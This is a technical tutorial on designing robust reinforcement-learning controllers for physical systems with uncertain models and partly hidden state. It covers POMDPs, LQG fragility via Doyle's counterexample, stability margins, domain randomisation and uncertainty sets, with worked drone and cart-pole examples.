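# Robust control with reinforcement learning when the model is uncertain and the state is partly hidden

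## The control problem and its terms

Robust control with reinforcement learning is a way to build controllers for machines whose physics the designer knows only roughly and whose sensors measure only part of what is happening. A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, usually many times a second. Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error, mostly in a simulator. A robust controller must work on every version of the machine the designer considers possible, not just the simulated one. Control engineers and AI researchers came to the problem separately and often use different words for the same thing. AI researchers call a controller a policy, and instead of a cost they use a reward, which is the cost with its sign changed.

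### A drone with a damaged blade

One example of the control problem is a small quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that has to hover over a fixed point with a slightly bent blade and a noisy position sensor. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a 31.5-gram commercial quadrotor, and their set-up provides numbers for each part of the problem.

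The *state* is everything about the drone at one instant that affects its future: position, orientation, linear and angular velocity, and the speed of each motor. The *action* is the command, four numbers giving total thrust and three rotation rates, which a simpler onboard controller then tracks. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, here 22 numbers covering the position error, the orientation, the velocities and the previous command. It omits the motor speeds, and the simulator adds random errors of about a millimetre to the position.

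The controller acts 50 times a second, and each new observation reflects the effects of earlier commands. This loop is called *feedback*. If the bent blade gives too little lift, the drone sinks, the height error grows and the controller commands more thrust, even if it has no information about the damage.

The *reward* is a score for each step. Saj and colleagues give 4 points for staying in the air and subtract 30 times the squared distance from the target in metres, smaller amounts for speed, turning and jerky commands, and 100 for a crash. A drone 10 centimetres off target therefore loses 0.3 of its 4 points, and at about 37 centimetres the position penalty cancels the bonus. The *return* is the total reward of a run. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward one second away counts for about 0.6 of an immediate one,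 and a perfect five-second hover has a discounted return of about 368 points. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, interpret the discount as a chance of the run ending, because the expected total is the same if rewards are not discounted but the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, here one per cent.

A *policy* is a rule that maps past observations and actions to the next action. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return.

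Mao, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *From Propeller Damage Estimation and Adaptation to Fault Tolerant Control*, note that a propeller's thrust at a given speed scales with the fourth power of its radius, so a blade 5 per cent shorter loses about 19 per cent of its thrust. They flew a 700-gram drone round a slow ellipse with a controller built for undamaged propellers. Its error along one axis was 9 centimetres with no damage, 23 centimetres when one propeller had lost 20 per cent of its thrust and 45 centimetres at 40 per cent. At 60 per cent the drone was unstable except at hover. In a similar test in *L1Quad* (2023), a quadrotor missing a quarter of one propeller crashed while flying a circle, but flew it safely with an adaptive correction running.

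### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard mathematical form for such a problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ), in which

- S, A and Ω are the sets of states, actions and observations;
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′;
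- γ is the discount factor.

The specification also includes a starting distribution over states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *model* is one such specification with every probability filled in. The theory goes back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965), which gave the general framework for controlling a system with finitely many states from incomplete observations.

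When the observation is the state itself, the POMDP reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), and with discounted rewards there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. When the state is partly hidden, two situations can produce the same observation but call for different commands, so a good policy has to use the past. A full record of the past grows without limit, so the controller can instead use the *belief*, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the controller has it, knowing more about the past would not improve its decisions.

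Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, the factor O weights that probability by how likely the reading is in that state, and the divisor makes the results add up to one.

A crude model of the drone has two states, over its landing pad and off it, and the action is "hold position". When the drone is over the pad, it drifts off with probability 0.2 per step, and when it is off the pad, it drifts back with probability 0.1. The sensor reads "off" with probability 0.7 when the drone is off the pad and 0.2 when it is over the pad. Suppose the belief gives probability 0.9 to over and 0.1 to off, and the next reading is "off".

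1. Prediction: the probability of being over the pad becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and that of being off it 0.27.
2. Weighing by the reading: 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.146 for over, and 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.189 for off.
3. Dividing by the total, 0.335: the new belief is 0.44 for over and 0.56 for off.

One bad reading moves the belief from 10 per cent to 56 per cent, and a second "off" reading would take it to 84 per cent. A policy can act on the belief as if it were a fully visible state, and may also choose an action for the information it brings. For instance, a short sideways move slightly reduces the reward but shows how the drone responds.

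### The linear case

One family of POMDPs has an exact solution. The state x, command u and measurement y are vectors, and the system is linear:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v

Here w and v are Gaussian noise with known covariances W and V, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight error and effort. A drone close to hover roughly follows this model. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) gives the solution in the following form.

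If the controller sees the whole state, the problem is the *linear quadratic regulator*, LQR. The best command is a fixed multiple of the state:

u = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXA

The matrix X determines the future cost from a given state and solves the Riccati equation X = Q + AᵀXA − AᵀXB(R + BᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXA.

If the controller sees only y, it needs an estimate x̂ of the state, which the *Kalman filter* provides:

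x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂), with L = AYCᵀ(CYCᵀ + V)⁻¹

The filter predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction by L times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. Y is the covariance of the estimation error and solves a Riccati equation of the same type. The filter is the same belief update as before, because the belief in a linear Gaussian system is always Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance describe it completely.

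*Linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control combines state feedback with state estimation by setting u = −Kx̂. The best controller treats the estimate x̂ as though it were the true state, and an engineer can compute the feedback gain K and the estimator gain L separately.

With a single coordinate and every constant set to 1, the Riccati equation becomes X² = X + 1, so X is 1.618 and K and L are both 0.618. In this example, the average cost per step is 1.62 when the controller has the exact state and 3.24, twice as much, when it has only the noisy measurement. Raising the sensor's noise variance from 1 to 9 lowers L to 0.28, because the estimator gives less weight to a noisier sensor.

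### Learning a policy from runs

Venkataraman and Seiler point out that LQG is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the negative of the cost. They advise against solving it that way when the matrices are available, because linear algebra gives the optimum directly. Reinforcement learning is for systems that have no such direct solution, such as those with nonlinear dynamics, motors that saturate, or rewards that include a crash penalty.

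The designer writes the policy as a function with adjustable numbers θ, typically the weights of a neural network. Each θ has an expected return J(θ). The *policy gradient*, ∇J(θ), is the list of rates at which the expected return changes with each number. Training repeatedly estimates the gradient from runs and then moves θ a small step along it.

The estimate does not require a formula for the physics. Suppose the policy picks actions at random, with probabilities π(a | h; θ) that depend on the history h. The probability of a whole run is then a product of factors from the system (the T's and O's) and factors from the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the system's terms drop out on differentiation because θ does not appear in them. What remains is

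∇J(θ) = E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) ]

where G is the return of the run. Everything inside the brackets is available from recorded runs, and averaging over many of them approximates the expectation.

Suppose a policy corrects or waits with equal probability, and let θ be the log-odds of correcting, so θ = 0. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is +0.5 for correcting and −0.5 for waiting. If runs with a correction return −2 on average and runs without one return −4, the estimated gradient is 0.5 × (−2) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−4) × (−0.5) = 0.5. An update with a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of correcting from 50 to 62 per cent.

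In practice, the estimates are noisy, because luck in a single run can swamp the effect of any one action. The main remedy is to use many runs. Saj and colleagues simulated 8,192 drones in parallel, and one full-length run of each yields about two million steps. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction (here 20 per cent) in one update. Their policy was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past observations. The same mathematics applies to training on hardware, but early policies perform badly and can break a real drone.

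Algorithms of this kind are called "model-free", which is a little misleading when the runs come from a simulator. The simulator is a model, and training raises the return on that model, using a gradient formula that does not refer to the real drone.

### Noise, hidden state and unknown parameters

The drone faces several kinds of uncertainty, which people often confuse. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), which trains one policy to fly many different quadrotors, separates them in its formulation. A random outside force, similar to gusts, is noise with known statistics. The motor speeds are hidden state because they change from moment to moment and most drones have no sensor for them. Mass, arm length, thrust curve and motor delay are parameters, which the simulator draws at the start of each run and holds constant.

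A controller cannot predict the next draw of pure noise from past data, so it can at best allow for its spread. It can estimate a hidden state, but the estimate becomes outdated as the state changes. Evidence about a constant parameter accumulates, so a policy with memory can narrow down the parameter's value during flight.

Treating a constant parameter as noise leads to serious errors. Suppose the damaged propeller has lost 40 per cent of its thrust, leaving a hovering drone 10 per cent short of lift. Without correction, the drone falls about 49 centimetres in the first second. If a designer instead models the shortfall as a random force of the same typical size, redrawn 50 times a second, the pushes mostly cancel and the typical displacement after one second is about 8 centimetres. Even a simulation with plenty of noise can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a constant defect.

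An unknown parameter also makes the belief unreliable. In the two-state example, the controller assumes a 0.2 chance of drifting off the pad. If the bent blade has raised that chance to 0.4, the correct belief after the first "off" reading is 0.74, but the controller still computes 0.56 because its model uses the old value.

One option is to treat the parameter as part of the hidden state and give it a probability distribution, as Eschmann and colleagues do. The belief then covers the blade as well as the position. This approach is only as good as the distribution, and for a bent blade there may be no reliable statistics to base it on. A designer may only be able to say that the loss of thrust is between 0 and 40 per cent.

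### Nominal model, uncertainty set and robust value

The *nominal model* is the single best guess that a designer uses when ignoring uncertainty. Saj and colleagues' nominal model was an undamaged drone weighing 31.5 grams. A controller they trained under those ideal conditions held the real drone in position with a root-mean-square error of 7.4 centimetres. The error rose to 16 centimetres when the drone carried a payload of a quarter of its weight.

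An *uncertainty set* is a collection of models that the designer assumes contains the true one, such as the models of a given type of drone for all masses between 31.5 and 39.4 grams. A *robust POMDP* is a POMDP whose probabilities are known only to lie in such a set. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between the agent and *nature*, an imagined opponent that picks the model from the set to hurt the agent. The paper uses a drone to distinguish two kinds of game. A dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, so nature picks once for the whole run (fixed uncertainty). Wind varies, so nature may pick again at every step (changing uncertainty).

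The *robust value* of a policy π is its expected return under the worst model m in the set U, and the robust control problem is to make that as large as possible:

max over π of ( min over m in U of J(π, m) )

The order matters because the policy is chosen first and nature responds to it. A policy's *optimality gap* is the distance between its robust value and the maximum robust value over all policies. Usage varies between authors, and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) reserves "robust value" for that maximum.

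In the one-coordinate LQR example, the command has strength B, nominally 1, and the uncertainty set contains every fixed B from 0.6 to 1. The controller observes the state but not B. For both gains in the table, the worst model is B = 0.6, where commands are weakest.

| Gain K | Average return at B = 1 | Average return at B = 0.6 (robust value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618, optimal for the nominal model | −1.62 | −2.29 |
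| 0.744, optimal for the worst model | −1.66 | −2.24 |

The higher gain is the robust choice. It does 0.04 per step worse on a healthy machine and 0.05 better on the weakest one, which is the nominal controller's optimality gap. Both differences are small. The example is forgiving because the controller observes the whole state; an LQG controller, which does not, can become unstable after a tiny change in the strength of its commands.

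The answer also depends on which values of B the designer includes in the set. A set that stops at B = 0.8 gives no guarantee for a drone with B = 0.6. A set that extends down to B = 0 includes a drone that does not respond to commands. That drone's position error grows without limit under any policy, so every policy has the same robust value, and maximising that value gives no basis for choosing one.

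## Checking how fragile the nominally optimal controller is

A controller that is optimal on the nominal model can fail on a machine that differs from that model by less than 0.1%. The risk depends heavily on whether the controller measures the whole state or has to estimate it. Checking for this fragility takes a few lines of linear algebra, so it belongs before any work on uncertainty sets or training.

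### Gain, phase and disk margins

A feedback loop is stable if deviations die out after a disturbance. When the machine and the controller are both linear, a fixed matrix maps their combined state at each step to the next, and the loop is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of that matrix has magnitude below 1. A *stability margin* measures how far the machine can depart from the model before an eigenvalue reaches magnitude 1.

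The *gain margin* is the range of constant factors g that can multiply the commands without making the loop unstable. The nominal value is g = 1. For the drone whose damaged propeller reduces its lift by 10 per cent, g is about 0.9.

The *phase margin* is the largest phase shift, in degrees, at which the loop is still stable. A delay shifts every sinusoidal signal in the loop by an angle that grows with the signal's frequency.

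Both margins come from the condition for a self-sustaining oscillation. Let L(ω) be the complex number whose size and angle give the amplification and phase shift of a sinusoid of frequency ω after one trip round the loop. Feedback subtracts the returning signal, so an oscillation sustains itself when L(ω) = −1. If the real machine multiplies the loop by a factor f, the loop reaches the edge of stability when f × L(ω) = −1 at some frequency. A positive real f changes only the gain, and an f of size 1 changes only the phase.

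*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives the example loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). The loop stays stable for any gain factor up to 3.6 or any phase shift up to 29.1 degrees. The phase limit occurs at 1.78 radians per second, where it corresponds to a delay of about 0.29 seconds.

Real machines differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time, and the *disk margin* allows for this. In its symmetric form the extra factor is f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is any complex number of size below α, and the disk margin is the largest α that keeps the loop stable. Seiler and colleagues give the formula

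α = 1 ÷ max over ω of |S(ω) − T(ω)|/2, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

For the loop above, α is 0.46, which guarantees stability for either a gain factor from 0.63 to 1.59 or a phase shift of up to 25.8 degrees, but not for every combination of the two. The worst combination, a gain factor of 1.23 with a lag of 23 degrees, makes the loop unstable, although the loop can withstand a gain factor of 3.6 on its own. Some authors report the upper end of the gain range, here 1.59, as the disk margin.

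Seiler and colleagues also construct a loop with a comfortable phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 0.2 to 2.1, but a small combined change in gain and phase destabilises it. They note that engineers who tuned simple controllers by hand rarely produced such loops, but that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can. Reinforcement learning is this kind of optimisation, so it can produce them too.

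### Seeing the state and estimating it

In continuous time, LQR with full state feedback satisfies |1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so its loop response L never comes within a distance of 1 of the point −1. Multiplying the loop gain by g moves the critical point from −1 to −1/g. For every g above one half, this point stays inside the circle that L cannot enter. Where |L| = 1, L differs in angle from −1 by at least 60 degrees, because it is at least 1 away. LQR therefore has a gain margin of at least 0.5 to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, whatever the system and the cost. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) shows that the same margins hold when the gains in different command channels change independently.

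LQG, which adds a Kalman filter, has no such guarantee. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads "There are none," settled what was then an open question.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states. The first state is driven by the second, the second by the command, and both grow if left alone. The sensor measures only the first. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the process noise pushes both states equally, with intensity σ. The optimal gains are then K = f × [1, 1] and L = d × [1, 1], with

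f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Suppose the true commands are m times as strong as the filter assumes. The closed loop is stable only if all the coefficients of its fourth-degree characteristic polynomial are positive. The constant term is 1 + (1 − m)df, so the loop is unstable when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). This limit is 1.056 with q = σ = 1, 1.0067 with both at 100, and 1.0009 with both at 1,000. Raising q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small.

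A university note on this system, *doyle counterexample*, lists the margins for q = σ = 1. LQR has a gain margin of 0.471 to infinity and a phase margin of 61.8 degrees. LQG has a gain margin of 0.92 to 1.06 and a phase margin of 9.0 degrees.

The fragility comes from the estimator, which predicts the effect of each command from the nominal B. If real commands are 1 per cent stronger, its prediction is off by an amount proportional to the command. The Kalman filter's design assumes that errors are independent of the commands, but this error depends on them, and the mistaken estimate feeds through K into the next command.

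### The discretised example

Venkataraman and Seiler converted Doyle's system to steps of 0.1 seconds so that they could treat it as a reinforcement learning problem. With semicolons separating rows, the matrices are

- A = [1.1052, 0.1105; 0, 1.1052], B = [0.0053; 0.1052], C = [1, 0];
- state cost 1,000(x₁ + x₂)² and command cost u²;
- process noise of variance 1,000 entering through [0.1105; 0.1052], and sensor noise of variance 1.

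The Riccati equations give K = [9.5193, 10.2579] and L = [1.1297; 1.0012]. The optimal average cost is 137,300 per step. The gain margin is 0.9802 to 1.0007, and the phase margin is 0.070 degrees.

If the controller had access to both states, the same K would keep the system stable for command strengths from 0.19 to 1.35 times nominal. Hiding one state lowers the upper limit from 35 per cent above nominal to 0.07 per cent above.

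The instability is also slow, so it is easy to miss. At the nominal gain, two of the closed loop's four eigenvalues are already about 0.997, so disturbances take half a minute to fade. If commands are 1 per cent too strong, one eigenvalue rises to about 1.008 and errors double roughly every eight and a half seconds. A five-second test run would look much like one on the nominal model.

To see whether learning avoids the problem, Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a policy without using the matrices. The policy was a two-state linear system with four adjustable numbers. They started gradient ascent from 30,000 random points, took 100 steps from each, and kept the best result.

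| Controller | Average cost per step | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The learned policy has a cost 8.3 per cent above the LQG optimum and becomes unstable if its commands are 1.1 per cent too strong. The LQG controller becomes unstable at 0.07 per cent. The learned policy's margin is slightly wider only because the search stopped short of the optimum, and a longer search would narrow it. The search used exact costs and gradients instead of averages over noisy runs, so the fragility comes from the objective. An algorithm that maximised the nominal return perfectly would find the LQG controller, which is too fragile to use in practice.

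### Randomising the gain during training

As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose multiplying the commands by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b. They tried b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 training runs at each level. Both the disk margin and the nominal cost grew with b, so choosing b means trading nominal performance against robustness. This is a small case of domain randomisation, which *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) describes as the dominant way to move policies from simulators to robots.

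The method works because a policy that is unstable for even a small share of the sampled gains has an infinite average cost over an unlimited horizon, so the optimum must stabilise essentially the whole range. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) makes this requirement explicit by searching only among controllers that stabilise every model in the distribution. Training runs are finite, however, and an error that doubles every eight seconds adds little to the cost of a five-second run, so the runs have to be long enough for slow instabilities to affect the return noticeably.

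Adding process noise in the simulator makes the controller more fragile on Doyle's example. More process noise makes the filter rely more on the sensor, which raises d and shrinks the headroom 1/(df). With q at 1,000, raising σ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the headroom from 0.09 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Process noise is the same whatever the controller does, whereas an error in gain grows with the size of the commands.

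The margins also depend on where the noise enters. *doyle counterexample* includes a version in which the filter's design assumes noise entering through the command channel, with q = 1. At a noise intensity of 1, the gain margin is only 0.908 to 1.08. It widens to 0.517 to 6.05 at 10⁶, and to 0.474 to 167 at 10¹², where the phase margin is 61.4 degrees and both margins are close to those of LQR. Noise in the command channel resembles the effect of a wrong gain, so a filter designed for that noise also tolerates a wrong gain. The controller performs worse on the nominal model, however, because the assumed noise is fictitious.

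In this example, reducing the reward's penalty on the state also widens the margins. Venkataraman and Seiler prefer the random gain because the effect of a reward change on robustness is hard to predict in a more complex problem.

Their other test is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped bending mode at 10. The LQG optimum has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091, given as the upper end of the gain range. They trained third-order policies, which cannot represent the fourth-order optimum, in 25 trials without random gain. The costs fell between 0.0075 and 0.0085, while the disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. One policy could therefore withstand a gain error of about 1 per cent and another about 30 per cent, though their costs were similar. Training with random gain again raised both the margins and the cost.

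Both systems are small and linear, and the random gain is the same kind of perturbation that the margins measure. The experiments do not show how well the method protects against other types of error, such as a missing sensor or a wrong drag coefficient.

### Limits that no training removes

In Doyle's system a better controller exists, and the nominal objective simply fails to select it. Other systems are hard for every controller. The difficulty comes from combining an *unstable pole*, a motion that grows by a factor p > 1 per step if left alone, with an *unstable zero*, a command sequence that grows by a factor q > 1 per step while the sensor reads nothing. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, use a classical bound for a system with one of each:

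max over ω of |T(ω)| ≥ |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|

T is the function used in the disk margin, and it gives the factor by which sensor noise appears in the controlled position. When p and q are close, the right-hand side is large for any controller, learned or not. The peak of T also limits robustness, because some combined gain and phase error of relative size 1/max|T| destabilises the loop.

Their test case is a one-metre pole balanced on a cart, with a camera that sees only one point on the pole. If that point is at the top, the system has no unstable zero. Lowering the point creates one, which moves closer to the system's unstable pole as the point descends. The reinforcement learning agent received the last 200 position estimates and trained for up to 10,000 episodes. Each run lasted at most 500 steps, or ten seconds. The table gives the bound for the linearised system and the average number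 of steps the agent kept the pole up.

| Height of visible point | Lower bound on peak of T | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | no unstable zero | 500 | 500 | 420 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 500 | 500 | 252 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 500 | 471 | 125 |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 89 | 93 | 81 |

The colour camera's position error was only 0.25 per cent of the range, and the depth camera's was 0.03 per cent. At 0.8 metres, that difference meant that the agent using the depth camera usually succeeded and the one using the colour camera never did.

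The bound does not explain the bottom row, where the agent failed even with exact measurements. Xu and colleagues designed a robust controller for that case from a linear model fitted to recordings of the full state. It balanced the pole at 0.7 metres from starting tilts of up to 6.3 degrees, even with the colour camera. The agent's starting tilts were under 3 degrees, so learning failed well before control became impossible. Xu and colleagues suggest that in such systems only near-optimal policies keep the system running long enough to produce an informative reward. When they fitted the model to camera estimates instead, their model-based controllers did worse than the agent in almost every condition.

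Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?*, explain part of the difficulty. Take a machine (A, B) under the command u = −Kx, and a second machine (A + ΔK, B + Δ), where Δ is a small matrix. Under that policy both have the same closed-loop matrix, A − BK, so their runs look alike and only exploratory commands tell them apart. Their policy gradients nevertheless differ by

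2ΔᵀP(A − BK)Γ

up to sign, where P measures the future cost of a deviation and Γ is the typical spread of the state. An estimate from limited data cannot be right for both machines, so the error is at least of this order for any way of estimating the gradient.

P and Γ both grow without limit as the loop approaches instability. With a single state and unit noise, Γ = 1/(1 − c²), where c is the closed-loop eigenvalue. Γ is 1.2 when c = 0.38, as in the one-coordinate LQR example, and 167 when c = 0.997, as in Doyle's example. Gradient estimates are therefore noisiest near the fragile optimum that training is meant to reach.

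For partly hidden systems, Ziemann and colleagues show that the error grows without bound as the product of command strength and sensor sensitivity goes to zero, and that rescaling the state does not help. They also construct stable, fully observed systems in which the error grows at least as fast as 4 to the power of the number of states. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of runs, so each extra state requires 16 times as many runs to keep the error the same.

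### What later work adds

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, turned the link between fragility and data into a theorem. Suppose one number θ in the model is unknown and a designer learns a linear controller from N recorded runs. For large N, the expected cost above the optimum, for the worst θ close to the true one, is at least

H/(4FN)

H is the curvature of the cost as the θ used to design the controller moves away from its true value, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how much can be learned about θ from one run. The bound covers every algorithm that maps such data to a linear controller, including one that takes a stack of past observations as input.

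Their version of Doyle's example uses the same small number σ for the sensor noise and the command penalty. As σ falls, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but H grows like 2,048/σ^1.5. Reducing σ tenfold therefore raises the data requirement about 32-fold. Learning gets harder with a better sensor because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive.

The same paper qualifies the contrast between LQR and LQG. LQR's guaranteed gain margin of 0.5 to infinity applies only in continuous time, and in discrete time even LQR has no margin that holds for every system. In the paper's example with the full state visible, the room for stronger commands is below 2√σ, which also vanishes as σ goes to zero. The curvature H then grows only like 9/√σ, so hiding the state is still far worse. Anyone designing a digital controller, which samples the system at intervals, should compute the margins even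 when the whole state is visible.

Lee and colleagues also find that the plain model-based approach, which fits θ by maximum likelihood and designs the controller as if the fit were exact, comes within a factor of two of the bound when data are plentiful. This result requires the model structure to be correct. If the designer fixes another entry of B at a value that is wrong by ε, the excess cost is about ε²H regardless of the number of runs, and H can be very large.

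*Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of finding any controller that stabilises the system. The algorithm starts from a heavily discounted problem, in which even a policy that does nothing has finite cost, and raises the discount factor in stages until the policy stabilises the real system. With partial observations, the set of stabilising policies can be disconnected, so gradient steps may not reach the best policy. The method learns memoryless policies and assumes that one of them stabilises the system, so it doesn't apply to Doyle's system, which no memoryless policy based on its sensor can stabilise. It guarantees stability on the training system but no stability margin. By contrast, *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) enforces a chosen disk margin after every training step.

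### Computing the margins before looking at the return

A designer can apply the following check to any candidate controller, whether it comes from a Riccati equation or from training.

1. Choose an operating point, such as hover, and write the machine and the policy as linear systems around it, including the policy's memory. For a neural network this means differentiating the network at that point. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) does this for controllers of a simulated quadcopter. Among networks with more than one hidden layer, it finds no relation between architecture and margin, so each trained network needs its own check.
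2. Insert a factor g in one command channel, vary it up and down from 1, and recompute the closed-loop eigenvalues until one reaches magnitude 1. Repeat for each command and each sensor. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses this method on an aircraft controller with a disturbance estimator. The estimator left the margins at the commands unchanged but put an upper limit of 32 decibels, a factor of 40, on the gain of one sensor.
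3. Find the smallest distance s between L(ω) and −1 over all frequencies. The loop then tolerates any phase shift below 2 arcsin(s/2), so s = 1 gives the 60 degrees of LQR and s = 0.1 gives under 6. Compute the disk margin as well, and vary several channels together, because checks on one channel at a time can be too optimistic.
4. If no linear description is available, measure the margins in simulation. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) does so for a learned autopilot by finding the largest gain increase and the longest delay that leave the loop stable. The runs should last long enough to expose a slow divergence.
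5. Compare the results with the errors expected in the real machine. Typical requirements are a factor of 2 in gain and 45 degrees of phase, which Seiler and colleagues consider sufficient only at frequencies where the design model is fairly accurate.
6. Compare returns only among the controllers that pass. If none does, try random gain in training, and compute the pole and zero bound to see whether any controller could pass. When the bound is the obstacle, moving or replacing a sensor is the only remedy, because more training cannot change the bound.

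## Stating what is uncertain and what counts as robust

Stability margins cover errors in gain and phase, but many real errors take other forms, such as a heavier payload or a sensor that gives wrong readings more often than expected. To train against them, the designer has to decide which models go into the uncertainty set, whether the worst case is chosen separately in each state, whether it is chosen once or repeatedly, and how to combine the returns on many models into one score. Each decision can change which policy scores best.

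### The shape of the set

The simplest set gives each physical parameter, such as mass or thrust loss, an interval. An engineer can measure such bounds, and every model in the set describes a machine that could exist. But mass affects the motion in every state, so changing it changes the model in all states at once, and the fast methods described below do not apply.

A finite list of models, such as an undamaged drone and drones with 20 and 40 per cent thrust loss, is easy to simulate but gives no guarantee for a 30 per cent loss. Optimising a policy over the list is also hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) reports that finding the policy with the best worst-case return is NP-hard in general, even for two models with a fully visible state, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Maximising the plain average over two models is also NP-hard.

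The third option is a ball. The designer takes the nominal distribution p over next states and includes every distribution q within some distance ρ, the radius. This suits transition probabilities that come from data. The most common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(s′) ln( q(s′)/p(s′) )

which is zero when q equals p and grows as q puts more weight on outcomes that p considers unlikely.

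Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 otherwise, so its nominal value is 90. With a radius of 0.05, the probability of success can fall to 0.793, where the divergence reaches 0.05. The worst-case value is therefore about 79.

With thousands of possible next states, searching over all distributions q would be slow. A dual formula replaces the search with a maximisation over one number, the *temperature* τ. In the form that *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) gives, with h(s′) the value of outcome s′,

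worst-case value = max over τ > 0 of [ −τ ln E( exp(−h(s′)/τ) ) − τρ ]

The expectation uses the nominal distribution. In the example, the best temperature is about 117, so exp(−100/117) is 0.426, the expectation is 0.9 × 0.426 + 0.1 = 0.484, and the formula gives 85.2 − 5.9 = 79.3. The worst distribution comes from multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−h/τ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Here the weights are 0.384 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.793 and 0.207. Lower temperatures shift more weight to bad outcomes. Any temperature gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice can only make the bound too low. For example, τ = 50 gives 72.8 and τ = 200 gives 77.4. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also states the formula for continuous outcomes, with an integral in place of the sum.

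The expectation is under the nominal model, so a learner can estimate it from runs of the nominal simulator. Algorithms that train against an adversary rely on this. With few samples, the estimate is too optimistic on average. Ten samples of the action above contain no failure 35 per cent of the time, and the formula then returns 100, with no reduction.

The choice of distance also determines which outcomes nature can introduce. Under the KL ball, q must give probability zero to anything p rules out. Suppose a crash worth −1,000 is possible in reality but has probability zero in the nominal model. The worst-case value over the KL ball is still 79.3. *Total variation* measures how much probability has to move to turn p into q. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it allows q to include outcomes that p rules out. With a total variation radius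 of 0.05, nature can move 0.05 of probability from success to the crash, and the value falls to 0.85 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.

The restriction is severe for a noise-free physics simulator, where each action has one possible next state. A KL ball of any radius then contains only the simulator's own prediction, so the uncertainty set allows no model error. Parameter intervals work better there, as does the *Wasserstein* distance, which multiplies the probability moved by the distance it moves. A radius of 1 centimetre allows every landing position to shift by 1 centimetre, or 1 per cent of them to shift by a metre. If the value changes by at most 200 points per metre, the expected value of the next state falls by at most 2 points.

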